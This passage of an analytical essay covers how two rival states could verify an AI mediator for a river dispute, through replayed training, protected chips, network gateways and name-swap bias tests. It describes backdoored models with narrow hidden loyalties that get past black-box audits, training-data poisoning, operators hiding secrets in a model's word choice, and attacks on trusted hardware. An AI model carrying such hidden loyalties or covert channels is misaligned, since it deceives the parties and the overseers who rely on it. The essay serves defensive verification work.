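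The record of each step contains fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after the step. It also contains the previous record's fingerprint, so nobody can remove or rewrite a record without breaking the chain. The program signs each record with a key that it uses only once, then derives the next key by a calculation that nobody can practically reverse, so a thief who steals the current key can't use it to recover earlier ones. The program uses the record of a step's results to determine whether to replay that step, so the trainer can't know beforehand which steps are safe to falsify. A person who has a particular document can also use the records to check whether the training used it. For instance, B could confirm that the training left out a discredited rainfall study.

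Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights, replaying 1% of the training steps. With the system, training the largest model on two processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace data in the quantities that earlier research had found were enough to poison a model.

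Those attempts spread the changes evenly over the run. An operator who altered only ten of the mediator's 10,000 steps would have about a 90% chance of escaping a check of 1% of the steps. A and B could have the program replay every step, which would roughly double the work, but they would then rely entirely on the program.

Their trust would depend on four main assumptions:

- **Nobody can break the hash functions and signatures.** This is reasonable even against a state, as long as A and B use well-studied standards.
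- **The trainer gets one attempt.** The verifier registers each run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure, which stops the trainer from starting again until the random checks happen to miss the cheating. A and B could write this into their treaty, but they would need a rule for real breakdowns, such as those that interrupted Gensyn's run.
- **The weights that leave one step are the ones that enter the next.** The recording program enforces this, so it holds only if the program does.
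- **The trainer cannot tamper with the recording program.** The program sits on the trainer's own computers. In the version that Liu and Sharma timed, only deliberately tangled code protects it and the secret keys inside it. They assume that the trainer can't modify the code, imitate it or extract it for use elsewhere.

The last assumption would probably fail against a state. If A operated the computers, its intelligence service could study the program for months, and one extracted key would let it sign a false record. Cryptographers have a poor record of hiding keys in software. Liu and Sharma cite a well-known technique published in 2003, and other researchers broke it the following year. Sandia's seismic station also kept its keys on a suspicious host's territory, but it had physical defences that software lacks. Protected hardware might provide something similar.

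Liu and Sharma's formal proofs assume a stronger connection, in which the recording program supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. That would be much more convincing to B but slower, and the figure of 1.19 does not include it. The faster version suits its original purpose, since a researcher who wants a better place on a leaderboard is unlikely to have the resources of an intelligence service. For a run as short as the mediator's, a full replay by each state takes more computing power but requires much less trust.

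### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust either the operator's software or its hardware. In the warhead scheme, the inspector learns only that two objects match. Similarly, the operator would prove that running the agreed program on the data with one fingerprint, starting from the weights with a second, produces the weights with a third. The verifier would not have to see the data or the weights, and checking the proof could take far less work than repeating the training.

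Producing the proof is the slow part. The operator must express the training as an enormous system of equations and prove that the numbers from the training run satisfy all of them. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each training step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 70 billion would need nearly two hours per step, and all 10,000 steps would take more than two years. They consider such methods usually too slow to be practical, and they describe a recent proposal for the largest models as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

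Faster proofs would not help A and B much with data that both have read, but they would be more useful if B contributed confidential records, such as studies of what would happen downstream if the dam failed. A zero-knowledge proof could show A that the operator had used the file B committed to and nothing else. But A could not use the proof to check whether the file was biased, because its contents would stay hidden. The states would need further proofs about those contents, for instance that no document mentioned a particular reservoir, and they would have to know in advance which properties to check.

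### Faithful training on tilted materials

After a complete replay, B can no longer blame the operator for a mediator that favours A, because the cause must lie in the base model or in something that both states signed. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit does not remove a model's biases but lets the auditor be certain which ones may be present. Their second point is too optimistic, because an auditor can know every document in the training data without knowing how the data affects the model. If machine-written summaries in the agreed data carried a hidden preference, a faithful replay would reproduce that preference.

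The replay also begins with the base model, so it does not verify how that model was trained. The developers of Olmo and Apertus published their data and methods, but rounding differences prevent anyone from repeating the pretraining exactly to confirm that it produces the published weights. Future developers could pretrain a capable model the way Gensyn trained Open-1B, so that others could check it step by step. Pretraining, the most expensive part of the work, would then take at least five times as long.

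A and B could each replay all 10,000 steps with their own software, on processors from different manufacturers, and obtain the same fingerprint. But the mediator would still have any bias from the base model that the agreed examples had not corrected.

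## Whose computers train and run the mediator

Since A and B can each afford to repeat all 10,000 training steps, neither has to trust the other's computers to train the mediator. Other disputants may have a model that is too large to train twice, or data too secret to share. A and B will lose the advantage themselves once the talks begin, because the mediator will then hold secrets from both of them. What each state has to trust depends on who houses the computers:

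| Arrangement | Who could tamper | What B has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A's machines, with inspection | A | Inspectors, cameras and A's chips |
| A neutral host's machines | The host, or anyone who bribes or hacks it | The host and its chips |
| A jointly controlled data centre | Anyone who gets past both states' guards | The guards, the locks and the chips |
| Separate runs, then a comparison | Each state, but only on its own machines | B's own machines |

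Inspection works better on buildings than on chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends security cameras, which data centres already use, to confirm that nobody moves or tampers with the chips or the checking equipment. Harack and colleagues would send many inspectors at the start, then bring them back at random, after hardware changes, or at the inspecting state's demand. But B could not use cameras in A's building to check whether a chip had left the factory with something extra inside. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Even if B destroyed a dozen chips to examine them, it could not be sure about the rest, because nobody can prove that two such chips are identical.

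A and B need to trust a neutral host less than a neutral mediator, because the host houses the machines but doesn't propose any terms. They may therefore be able to agree on a host even though they could not agree on a third country to mediate. The host could still seize the building, decide who may enter and monitor any signals that came out. Replaying the training would expose any changes the host made to it, but would not show whether the host had copied B's confidential data.

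In a jointly controlled data centre, nothing enters or leaves unless both states agree. Harack and colleagues would put it in a country aligned with neither, and suggest that each state might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device there without asking the other. That power would be alarming in a large AI project, but A and B would lose little, because they can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and would destroy only the secrets they had told the mediator. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but say that the main security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They had much larger facilities in mind, whereas the mediator can run on a few processors in a locked room, which is far easier to guard than a large data centre.

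### Separate runs and the compromised compiler

If A and B train separately, each follows the agreed specification on its own machines, and they compare the fingerprints of the results. Programmers have used a similar comparison to detect a form of sabotage that Ken Thompson described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into an executable, which computers run. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program accepted a password he knew for any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change. Whenever the altered compiler compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it inserted both changes into the new executable. He could then delete them from the source code, and later versions of the compiler would still contain them.

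Training software turns a specification into weights much as a compiler turns source code into an executable, and a saboteur could attack it in the same way. A and B might read every line of the training program and find nothing wrong, even though the compiler that built it had inserted code that slightly changed the weights whenever the program ran on their data. A compromised chip could also change the weights. Thompson warned that a well-hidden bug in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

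Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, his 2009 dissertation, uses an independent compiler to check a suspect one. In the simplest case, the suspect's makers say that they built it by compiling its source code with an earlier copy of itself:

1. The tester compiles the suspect's source code with an unrelated compiler. The result will not match the suspect, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave in the same way.
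2. The tester uses this result to compile the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the second result with the suspect. If the suspect contains only what its source code describes, the two should match bit for bit.

Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he had deliberately corrupted. In *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, he explains that the independent compiler could even be malicious, as long as its tricks do not affect this test. To defeat the test, an attacker has to corrupt every compiler involved, and the defender can choose the others after the attack.

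A and B could use Wheeler's method on their training software. They need only one comparison for the weights, because two honest runs should match immediately. They can also choose equipment late, as Wheeler advises. For example, after both states have published their fingerprints, B could repeat the run on processors bought from unrelated dealers abroad.

Neither state then has to trust a common chip, since A relies on A's run and B relies on B's. They rely on these assumptions instead:

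- Both runs start from the same files, which the fingerprints confirm.
- Honest runs match exactly, which requires bitwise reproducibility.
- Each state really controls its own machines. If A has broken into B's computers, it can make them report a match.
- Nobody has corrupted both sets of machines in the same way. A manufacturer that supplied both states could do this.
- Both states may see all the data.

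Comparing results also avoids the harder job of comparing chips. Wheeler notes that chip designers often cannot legally find out what is inside the components they license, although an X-ray technique reported in 2019 might one day show the inside of a whole chip without damaging it.

### What a protected chip can prove

If B contributes its confidential dam-failure studies, A cannot repeat the training. It needs evidence from the machine that did the work. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted with keys that the machine's owner does not have. It can also prove to somebody far away which software it has started, a procedure called remote attestation. Suppose B owns the machine and A wants to check it:

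1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When B starts the machine, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. A sends a new random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprint. The number stops B from reusing an old report.
4. A checks the signature, follows the certificate back to the manufacturer, and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed software.
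5. If everything matches, A sends any confidential data of its own, encrypted so that only the protected environment can read it. The agreed software checks the fingerprints of the data and the base model before training begins.

AI work needs graphics processors as well as an ordinary processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's recent graphics processors produce their own signed reports and release their encryption keys only after the checks succeed. Encryption also covers the links between processors, which protects the weights, questions and answers as they move around the machine.

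A valid report shows that a certified key signed the fingerprint of the agreed software, but not that the software is any good. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's version of the technology protects the environment and not the program inside it. A must also trust the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has kept copies of the signing keys, or its government can order it to certify a false key, an ordinary computer with no protection could pass every check. The certificate will therefore not reassure a state that regards the manufacturer's home country as B's ally.

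The owner of the machine is an even more obvious threat. *AMD SEV-SNP* says that the design assumes whoever physically hosts the machine won't attack the hardware. This is reasonable for a company that rents computers from a cloud provider, because the provider would ruin its business by opening the machines to steal data. B has no such business to protect, and attacking the hardware could help it win the river.

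Such attacks are practical. SecurityWeek reported on TEE.fail, a method developed at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory, records the traffic and uses it to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. The researchers said they could also defeat Nvidia's checks and run AI work without any protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who extracts the key from a machine at home and uses it to forge reports that seem to come from a trusted organisation's machines. It proposes that the organisation also vouch for its own machines. A and B could adapt this by registering each machine as they install it in their locked room and rejecting reports from any other. The guards would then protect the chips, so A and B would not have to rely on the chips' reports alone.

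Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose the stronger protection of sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor's design would be public, and a group of states could jointly control its rules. A and B could require the chip to run only the agreed weights and require both their signatures for any change. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes how such devices could confirm that a training run met agreed requirements without revealing its details. A would want this confirmation when the training involves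 B's confidential studies.

This design still needs a chip that both states trust, and they would have to monitor its manufacture, but it would be simpler than the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security. They also suggest making the devices stop working unless they receive regular updates, perhaps every three months. A and B should be careful with that option, because a state that disliked the mediator's proposals could refuse to sign the next update.

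In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated how long such technology would take to design and put in place:

| Technology | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Trusted execution environments secure enough for use between states | 1–4 years |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | 2–5 years |
| Mutually trusted data centre | 1–6 years |

They rated the feasibility of all three as medium, meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing technology in a year. They have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions "very optimistic". The figures assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A dispute over one river is unlikely to prompt an effort on that scale, so A and B would have to use whatever others had already built.

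### Watching the cables instead of the chips

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, start from the assumption that rivals will never trust the same chip. They would let the owner use any chips it likes and check everything that enters or leaves the building. Suppose the mediator runs in A's building, and B worries that A will smuggle out what B has told it. Every cable would pass through a gateway that works roughly as follows:

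1. The gateway rewrites the parts of each outgoing packet where A could hide a message, such as padding and connection numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals little. Where it needs random values, A and B generate them jointly, as they did the training seed.
2. A processor supplied by B computes fingerprints of the contents and sends B only those fingerprints.
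3. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives A a copy of everything on the line to B. A recomputes the fingerprints and confirms that nothing else has left.
4. B later picks some fingerprints to challenge. In a secure facility, A has to produce the matching data and show by replay that the agreed computation generated it.

The splitter replaces the trusted chip. It has no electronics to corrupt, and A can watch the line to B without being able to change what B receives.

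The gateway is useful only if data has no other way out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to physical security, and they mention radio signals, power lines and heat as possible routes. Harack and colleagues note that measuring a graphics processor's power use a thousand times a second can reveal data even when a trusted execution environment protects it. A could also hide information in the mediator's choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token if replay has to tolerate small rounding differences. A 1,000-token answer could then carry about 100 hidden bits, and B's lowest offer, as a whole number from 0 to 100, takes only 7. Exact replay would remove almost all of this hidden capacity.

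Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A single AI server would be enough to test the device, they say, and the mediator itself needs little more than one server.

### Is it still the same mediator?

After training, an operator can still bias the mediator without changing the weights, for example by adding a sentence to the standing instructions or trying different random seeds until the mediator gives an answer the operator likes. A and B should therefore sign a list of fingerprints that covers the weights, instructions, software, settings and the joint panel's rulings, and agree on how to generate the random seed for each answer.

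Checking these fingerprints before every session proves only that the right files are on the disk. The operator could show B those files and run the mediator from others. Attestation rules this out if B trusts the chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to confirm that the code and weights in use are the ones that earlier evaluators tested.

Alternatively, B can run its own copy of the mediator. B asks the official mediator and the copy the same question, using the same random seed, and compares the answers word for word. This is a good check on questions that contain no secrets. It fails in the real talks because the mediator's answer to B may depend on what A has said in private. B can't reproduce such an answer without A's secrets, which A will not share.

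A and B could solve this by putting two computers in their locked room, one from each state. Both computers would receive everything that either side told the mediator, run the same weights with the same seed, and send their answers to a comparison device, which would release an answer only if the two versions matched exactly. If A's computer altered a proposal, or hid B's lowest offer in the wording, the answers would differ and the device would block both. Comparing two pieces of text is easy, so the device could use old-fashioned chips that both states can inspect. Harack and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the hardware that fingerprints network traffic, and suggest adding a third system from a credible third party. With three computers, A and B could also see which one's answer differed from the others.

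A could still program its computer to send a signal by failing. For example, the computer might produce a mismatch if B would accept less than 50 units and work normally otherwise. Although this reveals only one bit, that bit is valuable to A. A and B should replace both computers after any mismatch and investigate before the talks resume. When the talks are over, they should destroy the memory of every computer that has been in the room, including their own.

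Updates are easier to control, because reliable fingerprint checks would reveal any change to the software or weights. The treaty could require both parties to sign each update, and engineers could first test the old and new versions on the same invented disputes. They should also prevent anyone from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw, which Scher and Thiergart call firmware roll-back protection. It is probably best to allow no updates during the talks, since most security updates protect computers connected to the internet, and the mediator's computer should not be connected.

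### Keeping each side's limits secret

Neither the operator nor the other state should be able to learn the limits that A or B confides to the mediator. Under one proposal, so far only an untested sketch, a language model would run inside a trusted execution environment, and the parties would learn very little about its reasoning. Both sides would first approve the code and instructions. Each would then send its true position, encrypted so that only the protected environment could read it. The model would look for a deal that both could accept. If it found one, it would report the minimum conditions. Otherwise, it would report only that no deal was possible and delete everything.

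A language model lets the parties describe their positions in ordinary words. B might accept less water in summer if A guaranteed a minimum flow in winter, which is hard to express as a single number. But the sketch depends on the same hardware that TEE.fail defeated, so A and B would still need their locked room.

Even perfect hardware would not stop the answers from revealing secrets. Suppose A needs at least $a$ = 40 of the river's 100 units, B needs at least $b$ = 45, and the mediator splits the remaining 15 equally. A's share is

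$$x = a + \frac{100 - a - b}{2} = 47.5.$$

A knows its own limit and the rule, so it can work backwards:

$$b = 100 + a - 2x = 100 + 40 - 95 = 45.$$

A now knows exactly how little B would accept. It can reject the proposal and offer B 45 units instead of 52.5.

The mediator could reveal less by rounding its proposals to the nearest ten units. It would then propose 50 units each, and A could conclude only that B's limit was between 30 and 50. But rounding can also make the mediator miss a deal. If A needed 52 units, giving A anywhere from 52 to 55 would satisfy both sides, but that range contains no multiple of ten.

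A bare yes or no reveals less, but the parties must not be able to ask repeatedly. A could find B's limit to the nearest unit in seven attempts by submitting a different false limit each time to halve the remaining range. A and B should therefore each make one submission per round, in a small number of rounds. A needs 40 units, so it can infer from even a single "no" that B has demanded more than 60.

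Even with secrecy, each state can gain by exaggerating its needs. If A claims to need 50 units instead of 40, the equal split gives it 52.5 instead of 47.5. If it claims 56, the two demands add up to 101, more than the 100 available, and there is no deal. Each state will exaggerate as much as it thinks it can without losing the deal, so the mediator may report that no deal is possible when one is.

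Deleting everything after the talks would keep both states' limits secret, but it would also destroy the evidence needed to check a later claim of bias. Harack and colleagues describe a way to lock data with a key from each party, so that neither can read it alone. A and B could lock a record of the sessions this way and open it in the locked room only to investigate a complaint. Either state could block an investigation by withholding its key, so the treaty should specify when each must hand its key over.

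## Giving both sides the weights

Anyone with the base model, data, code, settings and random seed can replay the mediator's training exactly and reproduce its weights to the last bit. If A and B each replay the training on their own machines, which is their strongest check on it, they each get a copy of the weights. They can still choose whether to give the public a copy. Alternatively, they can give up replay on their own machines and keep the weights in their locked room, where inspectors examine them under supervision.

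| | Public release | A copy for each state | Supervised access in a secure room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect | Anyone | A, B and the experts they hire | Approved inspectors, at agreed times |
| Tests on secret scenarios | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody there records the questions |
| Examination of internals | By any method | By any method | With tools both states allow in |
| Comparison with the base model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
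| Who can practise on the mediator | Anyone | A and B | Inspectors, for a short time |

### What a state can check alone

With its own copy, B can test the mediator on the situations it worries about most without telling anyone what they are. Suppose B's planners privately expect a five-year drought. They can write 500 drought scenarios, run each one with the states' names swapped, and keep the results to themselves. If B asked A or an outside auditor to run these tests, the scenarios would reveal B's forecast.

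B can also compare the mediator with its base model. Suppose that in an invented dispute the agreed standard gives the upstream state 50 units, the base model gives it 56 and the mediator gives it 51. Fine-tuning has then removed most of the base model's bias toward the upstream state. If the mediator gives 58, B should look for the training examples that increased the bias. If both models give 56, comparing them won't reveal the bias they share, so B also has to compare the mediator with the standard.

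Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, recommend that the United States and China cooperate on open-weight models because researchers anywhere can inspect them without blind trust or special infrastructure. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, an October 2026 paper on fully transparent models, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues accept that people who run a model themselves know it is the one they tested, but their main finding is that openness does much less for trust in language models than in ordinary software.

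### What the weights leave out

Every training example changes the same weights. The finished file contains no record of the individual changes, just as a total of 12 doesn't show whether somebody added 7 and 5 or 10 and 2. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) therefore uses a strict definition of white-box access, which requires an investigator to have the training data and the pipeline as well as the weights.

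Even when a developer publishes the training data alongside the weights, users can't confirm that the data produced the weights, according to Zingg and colleagues. A and B can confirm this for their own 10,000 steps, but for the base model they have to take the developer's word.

B can't tell from the weights whom the mediator favours either, unless B already knows roughly what to look for. Donaghy and colleagues observe that some preferences are difficult or impossible to detect until somebody analyses the subject they concern. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to push users towards extreme actions in favour of one politician, but only under narrow conditions. Auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about could hardly tell these models from normal ones. Knowing the name helped, but detection remained low.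 A and B each have an obvious suspect in the other, but the mediator might instead favour a third party, such as the state that buys A's electricity.

### Rehearsing against a private copy

The main drawback of giving A a copy is that A can rehearse. Before the talks, its staff can put their case to the copy thousands of times and learn which arguments win the most water, possibly without B finding out. The copy starts fresh each time, whereas a human mediator would remember the earlier attempts and soon refuse to go on.

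Reed Smith lawyers Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers predicted something similar for the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. In a collection of comments by Er, Smiley and colleagues (2025), *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, they imagined parties testing arguments on "shadow" models that imitate it, which would favor whoever had the most sophisticated tools. Three months later, the American Arbitration Association (2026) itself launched a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to give one party a simulated decision. The association suggests using that decision to develop a legal or negotiation strategy.

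The best measurements of how much rehearsal helps come from scientific publishing. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had an AI model review 984 papers, make superficial edits in response to its own reviews, and repeat the cycle ten times. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When the model reviewed the unedited papers again, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%, so noise accounted for much of the movement. Among papers that the human review process had rejected, editing raised scores for 42% and lowered them for 19%. These effects are small, but a government could run far more than ten rounds and use a much more capable model to do the editing.

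Some rehearsal does no harm. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, revised rejected papers on the advice of one AI reviewer and found that an independent AI reviewer also scored the later versions higher, so the papers may really have improved. If A discovers that the mediator misreads its hydrology report and writes a clearer one, B loses nothing it was entitled to. Rehearsal does harm when it exploits the mediator's quirks, as when A gains three units by presenting the same facts differently.

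A copy of the weights also threatens B's secrets once the talks begin. A knows what it told the mediator and what the mediator proposed, so it can run the copy with different guesses for the lowest offer B would accept and see which guess best explains the proposal. If the mediator split the difference, A could work this out by hand, but a copy makes the inference possible even when nobody can write down the mediator's rule. The main protections are coarse proposals and few rounds.

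### Equal copies in unequal hands

Suppose each way of presenting a state's case changes the state's share by a random amount with a standard deviation of one unit, and the state uses the best presentation it finds. Its gain then depends on how many presentations it can test. The computers that run these tests can also search the mediator for a hidden loyalty that, in this example, shows up in one scenario out of 10,000.

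| Tests | Average gain from rehearsal | Chance of meeting the hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 units | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 units | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 units | 63% |
| 100,000 | 4.4 units | over 99% |

If A can run 100,000 tests and B only 100, A gains 1.9 units more from rehearsal. A will also almost certainly find a flaw that B will almost certainly miss. Expertise widens the gap, because skilled staff don't search at random. Zingg and colleagues write that finding a vulnerability in a language model now depends mainly on how much computing power somebody will use, and that attackers who have the weights can do better than those who can only ask the model questions.

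A also has no reason to report a flaw that helps it. Suppose the mediator starts with ten flaws that each shift half a unit from A to B, and ten that each shift half a unit from B to A, so that overall it favours neither state. Each state reports only the flaws that hurt it. A finds nine of the ten that hurt A, B finds three of the ten that hurt B, and the engineers correct all twelve. One flaw against A and seven against B remain, so the mediator now favours A by three units.

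Something like this happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, while the researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. To see how much scores vary by chance, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

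B might not notice that it was losing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, and in some runs the company secretly gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. The models differed in bargaining skill, not in rehearsal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that the more capable model took the larger share when both came from the same developer's family, but that capability rank alone didn't determine the outcome between models from different developers.

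### Secrets, spread and doctored copies

A and B start from a published model, so sharing the weights puts only their own secrets at risk. A company that had built the mediator from its own closed model would be giving away its product. Zingg and colleagues cite research that extracted training text from models just by questioning them. They add that tests for whether a model learned from a particular document are generally weak but work better on fine-tuned models. If B's confidential dam-failure studies are in the training data, B should assume that A can learn something about them from the weights.

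Nobody can recall weights after a public release, and users can cheaply remove a model's safety training. This matters less than usual for the river mediator, because the base model is already public and the fine-tuning adds mostly skill at water disputes. A might use its copy to prepare for talks with another neighbour. The risks would be greater if the mediator were built on a model with dangerous abilities in, say, biology.

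Somebody could also alter a copy and pass it off as the original. A government looking for an excuse to leave the talks might post a doctored version that plainly favours the other side. A and B can expose the fraud by comparing fingerprints, but newspaper readers probably won't check them, so both governments should publish the original's fingerprint before the talks start.

Despite these drawbacks, a public release would bring in independent researchers, who might find flaws that disadvantage B and that B can't find itself. It would also give the weights to anyone who wants to manipulate the mediator. Zingg and colleagues think that openness currently helps attackers more than defenders, largely because developers have no cheap and reliable way to repair a language model. Light retraining sometimes only hides the fault better, and full retraining is expensive. A and B are in a better position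 because they can correct the data and repeat all 10,000 steps within days. They would then have to inspect the new mediator from the beginning, however, and a flaw in the base model would be much harder to fix. A and B should probably keep the weights to themselves until the talks end and hire outside researchers to help B.

### Reducing the advantage

Simultaneous release prevents either state from getting a head start, without weakening any of the earlier checks. A and B get it almost automatically, because neither can start the real training until they have drawn the seed together. It does not reduce the gap between a state that runs 100 tests and one that runs 100,000.

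Limiting the inspection period hurts a state's search for hidden loyalties more than its ability to rehearse its case. A state cut from 10,000 tests to 1,000 keeps 84% of its average gain from rehearsal, but its chance of encountering the hidden loyalty drops from 63% to 10%. A state can usually get close to the best presentation of its case quickly, while finding a rare trigger takes a long search. Outside evaluators of leading AI models already get days instead of weeks to test them, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

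A time limit also fails if the inspectors can recreate the weights at home. To prevent this, A and B would have to draw the training seed inside the locked room and keep it secret until the talks ended. Each state could bring in its own computer, replay the training there and leave the computer behind. After the talks, they would publish the seed and repeat the run at home. B would still get its full replay, but until then it would have to trust that nobody had tampered with its computer in the room.

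The inspectors could pass what they had learned to their own side's negotiators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean teams", people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. A could promise to keep its inspectors away from its negotiators, but B could not verify the promise. A could also fine-tune the same base model on the same data with a different seed, which would give it a model very similar to the mediator to practise on. This would be harder only if the training used something kept secret from A, such as B's confidential studies.

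Pooled computing for the weaker side is the most useful remedy, because the first tests matter most for rehearsal. Raising B from 100 tests to 10,000 closes about 70% of the rehearsal gap between B and a state that can run 100,000, and raises B's chance of encountering the hidden loyalty from 1% to 63%. B can also use the same machines to replay the training, which strengthens the earlier checks. A joint fund that buys computers for B is better than a shared facility, where A might see B's questions. Expertise is harder to supply, and B may have to recruit it abroad.

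A and B could also train several versions of the mediator with different seeds, check them all, and draw one at random after inspection closes. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted civil service candidates not to know which part of the syllabus the examiners would test. In the paper's model, a worker who doesn't know which of two tasks will pay better divides effort more evenly between them, provided the worker dislikes risk enough. However, this uncertainty also exposes the worker to more risk.

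The draw reduces rehearsal only if the versions react differently to the same argument. Let $r$ be the share of the variance in an argument's effect that is common to all $K$ versions. If A prepares the case that does best on average across them, its expected gain shrinks by the factor

$$\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{K}}.$$

With five versions and $r$ = 0.5, the factor is 0.77, and the gain from 10,000 candidate presentations falls from 3.9 units to 3.0. The gain falls to 1.7 if the versions' reactions are unrelated and stays at 3.9 if they are identical.

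Versions with the same base model and data will probably have a lot in common. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that rewriting 60 papers with AI raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points across three AI reviewers, including one from a different developer than the models that did the rewriting. Zingg and colleagues cite attacks that carried over even to unrelated models.

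Greater variety among the versions would make rehearsal less useful, but the outcome would depend more on which version was drawn. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a trial in which two successive versions of Claude decided the same 99 disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. They agreed on 88. In 10 of the other 11, the older version ruled for the customer and the newer one for the exchange. Before the draw, A and B should therefore compare the versions' proposals on invented disputes and discard any version whose proposals differ systematically from the agreed standard.

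Having several versions also requires more checking, since each needs its own replay, which A and B can manage, and its own tests. If a state divides 10,000 tests among five versions, its chance of finding a loyalty planted in only one of them drops from 63% to 18%. A loyalty that came from the base model or the shared data would probably be in all five, so tests on any version could find it, but choosing a version at random would not avoid it. The draw also has to happen as late as possible. If A holds copies of all five versions, it can start rehearsing against the chosen one as soon as it knows the result, and talks over a river can last for months.

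## Outside auditors and tests for favouritism

A and B can each run swap tests on a private copy of the mediator, but neither has much reason to believe the other's reported results. They need to agree on how to compute the test, how many disputes it requires and who will run it.

### Computing the swap test

Suppose testers write $n$ invented disputes over a river. For dispute $i$, let $x_i$ be the number of units the mediator proposes for the upstream state when that state has A's name. Let $x_i'$ be the number when the upstream state has B's name and everything else stays the same. The swap gap is the average difference:

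$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i - x_i'\right).$$

A positive gap means that the mediator gives extra water to whichever state is named A. The gap is twice this advantage, because swapping the names moves the advantage from the upstream state to the downstream one. If A's name brings one extra unit, the upstream state gets one unit too many in the first version and one too few in the second, so the gap is two units.

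| Invented dispute | Upstream share as A | Upstream share as B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 46 | 44 | 2 |
| Drought | 52 | 47 | 5 |
| Filling a new reservoir | 41 | 42 | −1 |
| Year after a flood | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Repairs to the dam | 38 | 38 | 0 |

The average gap here is 2 units, but five disputes are too few to be sure of it. The differences have a standard deviation of about 2.5 units, which gives a margin of error of about 3 units either way, so the true gap could be zero. With 100 disputes that vary as much as these, the margin would be 0.5 units. If A and B had agreed beforehand to tolerate a gap of up to one unit, 100 disputes with the same average gap would be enough to reject this mediator.

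An average can also hide favouritism. A mediator that favours A by five units in droughts and B by five units in wet years will have an average gap of zero if the test contains equal numbers of drought and wet-year disputes. B would still be worse off, because water is worth more in a drought. Testers should therefore compute separate gaps for droughts, floods and other categories. If they check 20 categories and flag any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, they should expect about one false alarm even from an impartial mediator. They can limit false alarms by choosing the categories in advance and retesting any flagged category on new disputes.

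The exchange has to cover every detail that could identify a state. If a case file calls the upstream state B but still mentions A's capital city, the mediator may infer which state is which. Language can also identify a state, so if the two ministries write in different languages, testers should translate each file into the other language and measure the effect of language separately from the effect of the name.

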